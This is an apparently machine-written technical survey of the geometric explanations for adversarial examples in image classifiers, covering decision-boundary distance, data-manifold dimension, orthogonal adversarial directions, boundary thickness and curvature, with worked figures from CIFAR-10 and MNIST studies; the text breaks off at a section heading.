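# Decision boundaries, data manifolds and adversarial examples: the geometric accounts and the evidence

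## What are decision boundaries, data manifolds and adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a machine-learning system's answer. The usual case is an image classifier, a neural network that names what a picture shows. Adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern to a photograph of a cat can make the network answer "truck". Researchers discovered the effect in neural networks more than a decade ago, and in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judge networks to be far less robust than human vision. There are several competing explanations. In the geometric ones, each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, and the proposed cause involves two shapes in that space: the surface where the network switches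 from one answer to another, and the much thinner region that real images occupy.

An image classifier is a function f that turns n numbers into c numbers. The n inputs are pixel values, here scaled from 0 to 1. The c outputs are scores, one per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3072 and c = 10.

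For two classes i and j, the difference between their scores, F = f_i − f_j, is positive where class i scores higher, negative where class j does, and zero on a surface in between. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calls this surface the pairwise boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary of the whole classifier as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. This boundary consists of pieces of pairwise boundaries, because a tie between "cat" and "dog" doesn't affect the predicted class at a point where "frog" outscores both.

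The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest change that moves it to the decision boundary. This length depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Figures in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image (eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale) has an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74.

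### The distance to a flat boundary

Close to an image x, a smooth F behaves almost like a linear function:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ

Here δ is the change to the image and ∇F is the gradient, the list of the n slopes of F with respect to each pixel value. Suppose the approximation is exact all the way to the boundary. The boundary is then a flat plane at right angles to the gradient, and δ reaches it when ∇F·δ = −F(x). Any part of δ at right angles to the gradient adds length without changing F, so the shortest solution runs straight along the gradient:

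δ = −F(x) ∇F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖², which has length |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

If the winning class leads by 0.5 and the gradient of that lead has length 2.5, the boundary is 0.2 away. With ten classes, we repeat this calculation for each of the nine rivals and keep the smallest distance. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score can be closer if its gap shrinks faster. In the L-infinity norm, the distance is the lead |F| divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, because every pixel can change by the full amount at once.

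Real networks are not linear, so the formula's accuracy depends on how much the boundary curves. An attack called DeepFool partly accounts for this curvature. It computes the step that would reach the boundary if it were flat, moves the image by that step, and repeats with a new gradient until the network's answer changes. Mickisch and colleagues use the length of the total change as their estimate of the distance to the boundary. This length is an upper bound, because there may be a shorter change that DeepFool did not find.

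If the change must stay inside a random m-dimensional subspace, a flat slice of the input space, only the part of the gradient in that slice matters. The distance to the boundary becomes |F| divided by the length of that part. By symmetry, this length is distributed as if the slice were fixed along m of the n coordinate axes and the gradient pointed in a random direction. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and m of them add up to about m/n. The part of the gradient in the slice is therefore about √(m/n) times as long as the whole gradient, which increases the distance to the boundary by a factor of about √(n/m).

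For a CIFAR-10 image whose boundary distance is 0.2, the distance within a random 200-dimensional subspace is 0.2 × √(3072/200), or about 0.8. Along a single random direction it is typically about 11. This last figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the average over coordinates is reliable for 200 of them but poor for one. On a flat boundary, roughly a third of random directions would reach the boundary within 11, and half would need more than 16. Spread evenly over the pixel values, a change of length 0.2 alters each value by less than one brightness step, while a change of length 11 alters each by about 50 steps, which anyone would see.

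Fawzi and colleagues proved the √(n/m) rule for linear classifiers, and for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They tested it with a small network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and with two larger networks on ImageNet, a big collection of web photographs. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest successful change, first in the full space and then in random subspaces with as few as one hundredth of its dimensions. The measured growth in distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted growth in every case, though individual images varied more in the smallest subspaces.

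The rule explains why the same network can withstand heavy random noise but fail under an invisible change. Nearly all of the random noise lies in directions that do not affect F. The rule also implies that an attacker who searches only one per cent of the dimensions needs a change just ten times longer. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate such a constrained attack with a change built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which altered a network's output without visibly altering the photograph.

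### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. Most attacks instead set a size limit ε and look for the most damaging change within it. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point nearby and computes the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. PGD takes this gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas training takes it with respect to the network's weights. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. If the resulting image is beyond ε or has pixel values outside the permitted range, PGD moves it to the nearest allowed point. PGD repeats this process, often for dozens of steps.

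Adversarial training uses such an attack at each training step to perturb the current batch of images and raise the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mickisch and colleagues (2020) reported that most other defences had been broken by stronger attacks soon after publication, and that researchers still regarded PGD-based adversarial training as the most reliable. They also reported that it tends to fit the particular attack used in training rather than improve robustness in general.

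Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within ε produces a wrong answer. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Evaluators can't check every point within that limit, so they run the strongest attacks available, such as the AutoAttack ensemble, and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Any published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack could lower. In the Salvatore study, a conventionally trained network classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

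### How thin is the data manifold?

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions than the n-dimensional space around it. The surface's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. Its codimension, n − d, is the number of independent directions that lead off it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial for images but repeat two standard arguments for it. The first is that randomly drawn pixels almost never form a recognisable picture, so pictures must fill a tiny part of the space. The second is that slightly changing a picture's brightness or contrast gives another picture, so pictures are not isolated points.

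The classical way to estimate d, the dimension of the data manifold, is to count neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a line, quadruples the number on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d on a d-dimensional surface. The ratios between the distances to an image's nearest few neighbours can therefore be used to estimate d. Pope and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood version of this method with between 3 and 20 neighbours. Their estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. As a check, they used an image generator to produce pictures of dogs with only ten of its internal settings free to vary, and the estimates were close to ten.

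That check does not rule out errors at higher dimensions, and later work suggests there are some. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested common neighbour-based estimators on spheres of known dimension between 10 and 40. They gave values that were too low, and the error grew with the dimension. The paper's own estimator recovered the correct dimension of the spheres, and it gives higher values than the common estimators for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The correction is modest, though, since all the neighbour-based methods, including the new one, give values between 13 and 31 for the individual MNIST digits examined.

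Diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, give much larger estimates. If data on a d-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space is blurred with random noise of small width σ, the probability density at a point on the surface scales as σ^(d−n), because the noise thins the data out only along the n − d directions that lead away from the surface. A trained diffusion model contains enough information about the blurred density to estimate this exponent, and therefore d. In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) obtained average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for a similar collection of clothing images. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a related technique to estimate the dimension of each digit separately, with results from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. So a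 dataset may lie on several surfaces of different dimensions rather than on a single surface.

These dimension estimates have several weaknesses. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced their simple network with the stronger type that realistic images require, their automatic procedure stopped giving sensible dimensions, although it still ranked images correctly from simple to complex. *FiGuRO* (2026) adds that simple networks can underfit a complicated surface, which raises the estimate. Estimates also fall when there is too little training data. In *Losing dimensions* (2024), Achilli, Ventura and colleagues cut the training set from around ten thousand images to below one thousand, and the apparent dimension fell towards zero as the model began to memorise single images. Ong and colleagues point out that images with noisy pixels strictly occupy every dimension of the space, so the estimate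 depends on how small a variation one agrees to ignore.

Estimates differ most for faces. *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* (2021) estimates about 2,700 dimensions for the CelebA collection of celebrity portraits, reduced to 3,072 pixel values, while Pope and colleagues estimate 9 to 26 for the same collection. No exact value of d is therefore very reliable. But the geometric accounts mostly require only that many directions lead off the manifold, and the evidence supports this, apart from the 2,700 estimate for faces. Even if MNIST has 130 dimensions, 654 of the 784 independent directions in its pixel space lead off the manifold.

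Principal component analysis (PCA), a cruder measure, supports the same conclusion. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of these directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the counts are 86 and 153.

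A linear count of this kind can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension. If exactly one pixel is lit in a row of 100, its position determines the whole image, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet PCA needs 95 components to hold 95% of the variance, because each position lights a different pixel and moving the light along the row changes the image in a new direction at every step. Curved surfaces inflate linear counts in this way. The 95% cut-off lowers the count instead, because it leaves out the remaining 2,856 directions for CIFAR-10. Those directions share only 5% of the variance, but some may carry real but faint differences between images.

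### On-manifold and off-manifold perturbations

At each point, a smooth d-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space has d tangent directions, which run along it, and n − d normal directions, which are at right angles to it. Every change δ is the sum of a tangent part, called the on-manifold perturbation, and a normal part, called the off-manifold perturbation. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of δ. If the surface is curved, this split is accurate only for small steps, because a step along the tangent leaves the surface. For example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent of a circle of radius 1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. For real images the surface is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it before they can split δ.

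To illustrate the split in two dimensions, let the data manifold be a horizontal line in a plane, with all cats at (−1, 0) and all dogs at (1, 0). The plane has two dimensions and the line has one, so the codimension is 1. Let the network's score difference, dog minus cat, be F = x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is the position along the line and x₂ is the height above it. F is −1 for every cat and 1 for every dog, so the classifier makes no mistakes. A cat moved along the line reaches the decision boundary after a distance of 1, halfway to the dogs, but a cat moved straight up reaches it after only 0.1. By the flat-boundary formula, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (0.0099, 0.099), and 99% of its squared length comes from the off-manifold component.

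Melamed and colleagues explain that a change of answer of this second kind is especially unwelcome because a perturbation at right angles to the data moves the cat image further from every real example, of dogs as well as cats.

The √(n/m) rule gives a baseline for real networks. If the gradient of F were unrelated to the data manifold, the tangent directions would act like a random subspace with m = d, and a flat boundary would be √(n/d) times further away along the manifold than in the full space. For the CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.2, the baseline distance along the manifold is about 2.2 if d is 26 and about 0.75 if d is 216. An on-manifold distance well above this baseline means that the network's gradient points off the manifold more than it would by chance.

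## How close is the decision boundary to ordinary images?

The calculations above assume the boundary distance is known, but Mickisch and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network. Researchers instead search for a small change to the image that alters the predicted class, and use the length of that change as an estimate. If the network classifies x and x + δ differently, the straight path between them must cross the decision boundary, so the boundary distance is at most the length of δ.

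DeepFool is a common choice for this search because it is fast and tends to find small changes. It sometimes fails, in which case Mickisch and colleagues add random noise to the image and rerun DeepFool until it succeeds.

A successful attack ends slightly beyond the boundary, and bisection can remove the overshoot. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, start with two images on opposite sides of the boundary and classify the midpoint between them. The midpoint replaces whichever image shares its class. Each step halves the distance between the two images, so ten steps shrink it about a thousandfold. They stop when the network's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. The procedure fails if a midpoint lands in a third class.

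Bisection also works along a single direction, starting from the image and any point further out where the classifier's answer differs. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may find a later crossing and again overestimate the distance. A line search avoids most of this error by moving outwards in small steps until the answer changes.

Since all these errors go the same way, a short measured distance is much stronger evidence than a long one. A short distance comes with an actual image that the network misclassifies, while a long one may only mean that the attack failed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a likely example of such a failure in an adversarially trained version of the photograph classifier Inception v3. A search guided by the gradient found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the test points, but at least 90 independent ones for most of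 the rest. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, in which training spoils the gradient that attacks rely on but leaves the boundary roughly where it was. Formal verification could settle such cases by proving that no change below a certain length alters the answer, and Mickisch and colleagues recommend it as a check on their own estimates.

### Distances in different directions and during training

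For the ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, √n is about 400, so by the √(n/m) rule random noise has to be roughly 400 times as long as the shortest adversarial change. They show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network relabelled "artichoke" under three different changes. The random noise was plainly visible. The shortest change within a random ten-dimensional subspace, about 120 times as long as the adversarial change by the same rule, was much fainter, and the unrestricted adversarial change was fainter still.

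Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, added a more natural direction to this comparison, towards the nearest test image of another class. They used a line search from MNIST digits to find the boundaries of a neural network and two simpler classifiers. The boundary was much closer in the adversarial direction than towards the nearest digit of another class, and it was furthest away towards a random pixel pattern.

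They also compared boundaries between classifiers. For most pairs, and in all three kinds of direction, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, but only 0.32 from a second network's boundary. This is why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change designed for one network also fools another. The boundary's closeness to the image is therefore also unlikely to be an accident of one training run. An early form of adversarial training increased the distance between the two boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, which was too little to stop the transfer.

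Mickisch and colleagues measured how the distance between images and the decision boundary changed during training. Their main example is a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they used DeepFool to estimate the distance for random samples of 1,000 images. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then declined, and it kept declining after the error rates had almost stopped improving. The average distance was about the same for training and test images, so the unfamiliarity of test images does not alone explain why the boundary is close.

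Neither overfitting nor limited network size explains the shrinking distance well. Overfitting would raise the test error, but the test error was still falling as the distance shrank. If the network were too small to be both accurate and robust, the distance would shrink under any training method, but it did not shrink when the same architecture was trained adversarially. The flat-boundary formula, lead divided by gradient length, suggests a partial explanation. Training normally widens the lead, so if the distance still shrinks, the gradient must be growing faster than the lead.

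Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the training loss penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images, until it passes some of them. These newly corrected images then sit just inside the right class region and lower the average distance for correctly classified images. But the boundary also moved closer to correctly classified images in general, and Mickisch and colleagues do not think the newly corrected images fully explain this.

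For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of every batch with PGD images. The average distance to the boundary then stayed fairly high on Fashion-MNIST, with a slight decline. On MNIST, the final L2 distance was nearly twice that of standard training. The attack used in training limited the L-infinity norm, so some of the protection carried over to L2. All these figures depend on DeepFool alone, which could overestimate the distances if the gradients were masked. The researchers state that the pattern also holds for CIFAR-10, but they say in an appendix that those results will appear in a later version.

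### How many independent directions lead to the boundary?

A short distance to the boundary in one direction could mean either that the boundary is broad or that a thin spike of it reaches towards the image. One way to tell is to count orthogonal adversarial directions, which are directions at right angles to one another that all reach the boundary within a given distance.

Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance D, and the attacker can make changes of length up to ε. A direction reaches the boundary within that limit if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least D/ε. For a set of orthogonal directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of them can reach the boundary. If the boundary is at distance 1 and the limit is 5, there can be 25 such directions, all at the same angle to the gradient. A large number of successful orthogonal directions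 therefore doesn't require a complicated boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to find such sets on MNIST, limiting perturbations to an L2 norm of 5. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 orthogonal directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions, again with length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so perturbations between the directions are adversarial too. For convolutional networks, the average fell to 15 directions, of which only about 2 transferred. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for 30% of the photographs tested on the standard Inception v3.

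Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in the MNIST counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1 before showing the image to the network. This changes the direction of the perturbation when some pixels are clipped and others are not. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped directions was still exactly at right angles. The figure of 44 is therefore unreliable as a dimension. The success of the random mixtures is less affected, because it depends on how much of the neighbourhood the network misclassifies rather than on exact right angles.

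### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues designed a search that respects the pixel range from the start. It looks for the shortest change δ that makes the network's answer wrong, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and is at right angles to all the changes found before. In practice, an optimiser minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

subject to those three conditions. Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and κ sets the weight on length. The result is an ordered list. The first change points to the closest piece of boundary that the optimiser can find, the second to the closest piece at right angles to the first, and so on. The search is greedy, because it never revisits an earlier choice, so each distance is again an upper bound.

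Paiton and colleagues ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70, each in one version with standard training and one with adversarial training. To save computing time, they stopped the search after it had found 50 orthogonal directions for each image. They then examined the space between these directions by drawing 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first m and using bisection to find the boundary along each one.

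The distances grew slowly. The table below shows the share of the 100 images for which a change of a given L2 length along the first or tenth direction reached the boundary. Each share is 1 minus the ratio of the accuracy that Paiton and colleagues report at that length to the accuracy on unchanged images.

| Length of change | Standard training, direction 1 | Standard training, direction 10 | Adversarial training, direction 1 | Adversarial training, direction 10 |
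|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the network with standard training, a change of 0.25 was enough to move nearly every image across the decision boundary along the first direction, and almost nine in ten along the tenth. The authors judged that the changes became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction in this network, and at around the twentieth in the network with adversarial training.

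Random directions between the fifty axes gave similar results. As the subspace grew, the average distance and its spread both rose smoothly, with the largest increase in the first few dimensions. For each subspace, Paiton and colleagues divided the longest distance along any random direction by the longest distance along an axis. This ratio was usually low, but in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along them.

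These measurements count against two older accounts of adversarial examples. In one, which Paiton and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples are isolated pockets of error scattered around each image. In the other, the boundary has thin spikes that point towards the image. Under either account, random directions would usually miss the pockets or spikes, and the distance to the boundary would vary widely between directions. Instead, many random directions reached the boundary at a similar distance. However, the evidence covers only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and the search chose those 50 because the boundary was close along them. The region of wrong answers could still be very thin in most of the other dimensions.

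The fifty directions also rule out a very simple boundary. If the boundary were a single flat plane, the greedy search would succeed only once, because its first change would run straight along the gradient and every direction at right angles to that would be parallel to the plane. With ten classes, there could be up to nine flat pieces, one for each rival class, and so up to nine directions. Finding more than nine means that either the boundary bends or the search missed the shortest change early on and left part of it for later directions. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature separately and found that the boundary bends.

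Adversarial training affected distance far more than architecture did. The two networks with standard training had nearly the same distances, despite their difference in size. Among the networks with adversarial training, the WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the ResNet, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest. Adversarial training also made distances more uniform within each subspace.

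Adversarial training had a less clear effect on which wrong classes lie near an image. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class that the network assigned at each of the fifty boundary points and computed the entropy of these classes, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and lowered it for birds and ships. The researchers interpret this to mean that the classes across the boundary from an image are less related to it in meaning, but ten images per class is weak evidence for that. In the WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six classes, and it fell for cats, for which it had clearly risen in the ResNet-50. The perturbed images also suggest something different, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 seemed to need more meaningful changes.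 For instance, ships that it classified as cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along random directions, but reported it only if the boundary point was a valid image. This was true for at least 40% of the directions with standard training and at least 60% with adversarial training. If the discarded points tended to be farther away, the published averages are too low. Random variation in the sampling is a smaller concern, because repeating the sampling with ten different seeds for one image changed the average by less than 1%.

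The results for MNIST weaken the claim of slow growth. Paiton and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, but the accuracy figures for the two datasets differ a good deal. With standard training, a change of length 2 reached the boundary for about 98% of digits along the first direction, 15% along the fifth and 5% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding more to the pixel range, since most pixels in a digit are almost fully black or white and can change in only one direction. The finding of a broad, nearby boundary therefore applies to CIFAR-10. It rests on 100 images and one training run per network, and it comes from a new preprint that other groups have had little time to check.

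### The boundary is closest along directions that help classification

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that a network's decision boundary lies close to the data mainly along directions that help distinguish the classes.

They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions. A single direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained only random noise. They trained a ten-layer network, then measured the distance to its decision boundary with a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen subspace. The median distance was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 within the 99 noise dimensions, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of those 99. The network was therefore much less sensitive to the noise directions, though not completely insensitive.

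For real photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). They measured the distance to the boundary when the image could change only along a small group of these patterns. For MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even, which suggests that networks trained on it also use fine patterns.

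To test whether these differences came from the architecture, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. For MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too. For CIFAR-10, they removed all the high frequencies from the training images. A new network trained on the filtered images was insensitive to high frequencies, and an existing network became insensitive to them after a few more epochs of training on those images.

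The fine patterns were mostly unnecessary. The network trained without them was only about 3 percentage points less accurate on the original photographs. But a network trained on the original photographs classified only 27% of the filtered ones correctly. Its boundary lay close to the images in the direction of the fine patterns, so removing those patterns pushed most images across it. People barely notice these patterns, so an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture.

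The experiments are good evidence that the data determine where the boundary comes close, but they don't show that every close direction is useful. Frequency bands divide the input space coarsely, and each contains both useful and useless directions. In the artificial test, the boundary was also at a finite distance along the noise directions, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that one would expect this even from a linear classifier that separated the training data perfectly.

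Small changes to the training data can greatly change the decision boundary. In a second artificial dataset, one direction separated the classes by a small gap ε, and another separated them into wide alternating stripes. The network relied almost entirely on the stripes when ε was below 0.2, but switched to the gap when ε was above 0.5. Adversarial training may work in a similar way. In networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were concentrated in low frequencies, but the boundary moved away from the images most along high frequencies, where the perturbations were very small.

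Training can also move the boundary near some images much more than near others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, altered 100 of its training images, each by the smallest change that made the network misclassify it, and continued training. The boundary moved a long way from those 100 images in the direction of the original changes. It moved much less around 1,000 other images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

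### Boundary thickness

Boundary distance depends only on where two classes tie. It does not depend on how quickly the network's confidence changes on the way there. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, introduced boundary thickness to measure this. Take two inputs x_r and x_s that the network assigns to classes i and j. Let g(x) be the network's probability for class i minus its probability for class j, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 where the two tie. Boundary thickness is

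Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ], where x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s

As t goes from 0 to 1, x(t) moves in a straight line from x_s to x_r. The indicator 1{…} is 1 where g lies between the limits α and β, and 0 elsewhere. The integral is the fraction of the line on which g is in this range, and multiplying it by ‖x_r − x_s‖ gives a length. E averages this length over many pairs of x_r and x_s. In the experiments, x_r is a random training image, x_s is an adversarial version of it aimed at a random other class, α is 0 and β is 0.75. Thickness is then the length of the path from the point where the two classes tie to the point where class i leads by 0.75.

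A linear classifier with two classes shows how thickness differs from boundary distance. Its probability for one class is σ(w·x + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The lead of that class reaches 0.75 when w·x + b is about 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95/‖w‖. Doubling w and b doesn't move the boundary, where w·x + b = 0, so every boundary distance stays the same. But it halves the thickness, because confidence then rises twice as fast on either side.

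Boundary distance is a special case of this definition. If α = 0, β = 1 and x_s is the point on the boundary closest to x_r, the whole path counts and its length is the boundary distance of x_r. Yang and colleagues show that taking the smallest value over a dataset, instead of the average, gives the classical margin, the boundary distance of the image closest to the boundary.

They measured thickness on CIFAR-10 for several architectures trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), with standard weight decay, or with mixup. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. In every architecture, mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Thickness also fell each time they cut the learning rate, at epochs 100 and 150. Training methods that gave thicker boundaries also gave higher accuracy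 on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated weather.

Yang and colleagues studied the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images in adversarially trained networks. They tried five common ways to limit overfitting, including early stopping and stronger weight decay. All five thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap, but the margin did not distinguish networks with a large gap from those with a small one.

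These results are correlations, and part of the link follows from the training methods themselves. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which by the formula above thickens a linear boundary even if the boundary doesn't move. Mixup directly trains the network to change its confidence gradually between images, and Yang and colleagues prove that minimising the mixup loss maximises thickness. Thick boundaries are therefore expected in these networks. The networks also handle corrupted images better, which is informative, but the weight penalty or the blended images could cause this independently of thickness. Yang and colleagues also used the idea more directly, designing a training method to thicken the boundary further. It mixes images with random noise as well as with one another, and it improved on plain mixup against both adversarial attacks and corruptions.

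## Is the decision boundary flat or curved near the data?

The flat-boundary formula, lead divided by gradient length, is exact only if the boundary does not bend. The fifty orthogonal directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each CIFAR-10 image suggest that the boundary bends. Both the amount and the direction of bending matter, because a boundary that curves around an image is easier to reach along a slanted direction than one that curves away.

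### Principal curvatures

Let x be an image of class i, j a rival class, and z a point on the boundary between classes i and j. As before, F = f_i − f_j. The gradient ∇F at z is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the side where f_i > f_j, which contains x. The n − 1 directions perpendicular to ∇F span the tangent space, the flat plane that touches the boundary at z.

To measure bending in a tangent direction v of length 1, cut the boundary with the two-dimensional plane that contains v and ∇F. The cut is a curve, and its curvature at z is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. The Hessian H, the n × n matrix of second derivatives of F, gives this number directly. A small step t along v changes F by about ½t²vᵀHv, since the first-order change along a tangent direction is zero. Returning to F = 0 then takes a move of −½t²vᵀHv/‖∇F‖ along the gradient.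 A circle of curvature κ departs from its tangent by about ½κt², so

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

With this sign convention, κ is positive where the boundary curves towards x, like a bowl with x inside it, and negative where the boundary curves away from x, like a ball with x outside it.

The matrix P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/‖∇F‖² removes any vector's component along the gradient. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of −PHP/‖∇F‖ within the tangent space, and the matching eigenvectors are the principal directions. Each boundary point of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures, and the mean curvature is their average.

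A two-dimensional example shows how curvature changes the distance to the boundary. The image is at (0, 0), the nearest boundary point is at (0, 1), and the boundary is either a straight line or a circle of radius 2. The table gives the distance to each boundary at various angles from the direction of the nearest point.

| Angle from the shortest route | Curvature 0.5 | Flat | Curvature −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
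| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 60° | 1.30 | 2.00 | never |
| 90° | 1.73 | never | never |

The shortest change has length 1 in all three cases, so curvature at the nearest point leaves the shortest distance to the boundary unchanged but affects the distance in every other direction. With positive curvature, even a step at right angles to the gradient crosses the boundary if it is large enough.

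Paiton and colleagues point out that positive curvature at the nearest boundary point can be at most 1 divided by that point's distance from the image. For an image at distance 0.2, the limit is 5. If the boundary curved around the image with a radius smaller than the distance, points to either side would be closer to the image, and the original point would no longer be the nearest. Negative curvature has no such limit.

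### Curvature in piecewise linear networks

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into many small regions and is linear within each. Its decision boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The Hessian is zero inside a facet and doesn't exist at a crease, so the boundary's curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, as Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) acknowledge in an appendix to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*

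They get round this by comparing gradients a short distance h apart:

Hv ≈ [∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)] / h

This measures how much the gradient turns between the two points, including at every crease between them. Jetley and colleagues describe the result as the curvature of an implicit smooth approximation to the boundary.

A regular polygon with 100 sides drawn inside a circle of radius 1 illustrates the effect of the step size h. Each side is 0.063 long, and the outline turns by 0.063 radians at each corner. A step of 0.001 along one side gives a curvature of 0, and across a corner it gives 63. Steps of 0.5 cross seven or eight corners and give 0.9 or 1.0, close to the circle's true curvature of 1. A finite-difference estimate therefore measures curvature at the scale of h, and two studies that use different values of h may report different curvatures for the same network.

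Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and report little effect on accuracy. Their curvature measurements are better defined as a result, but cover only smooth networks. The researchers leave non-smooth networks to future work.

### Most directions are nearly flat

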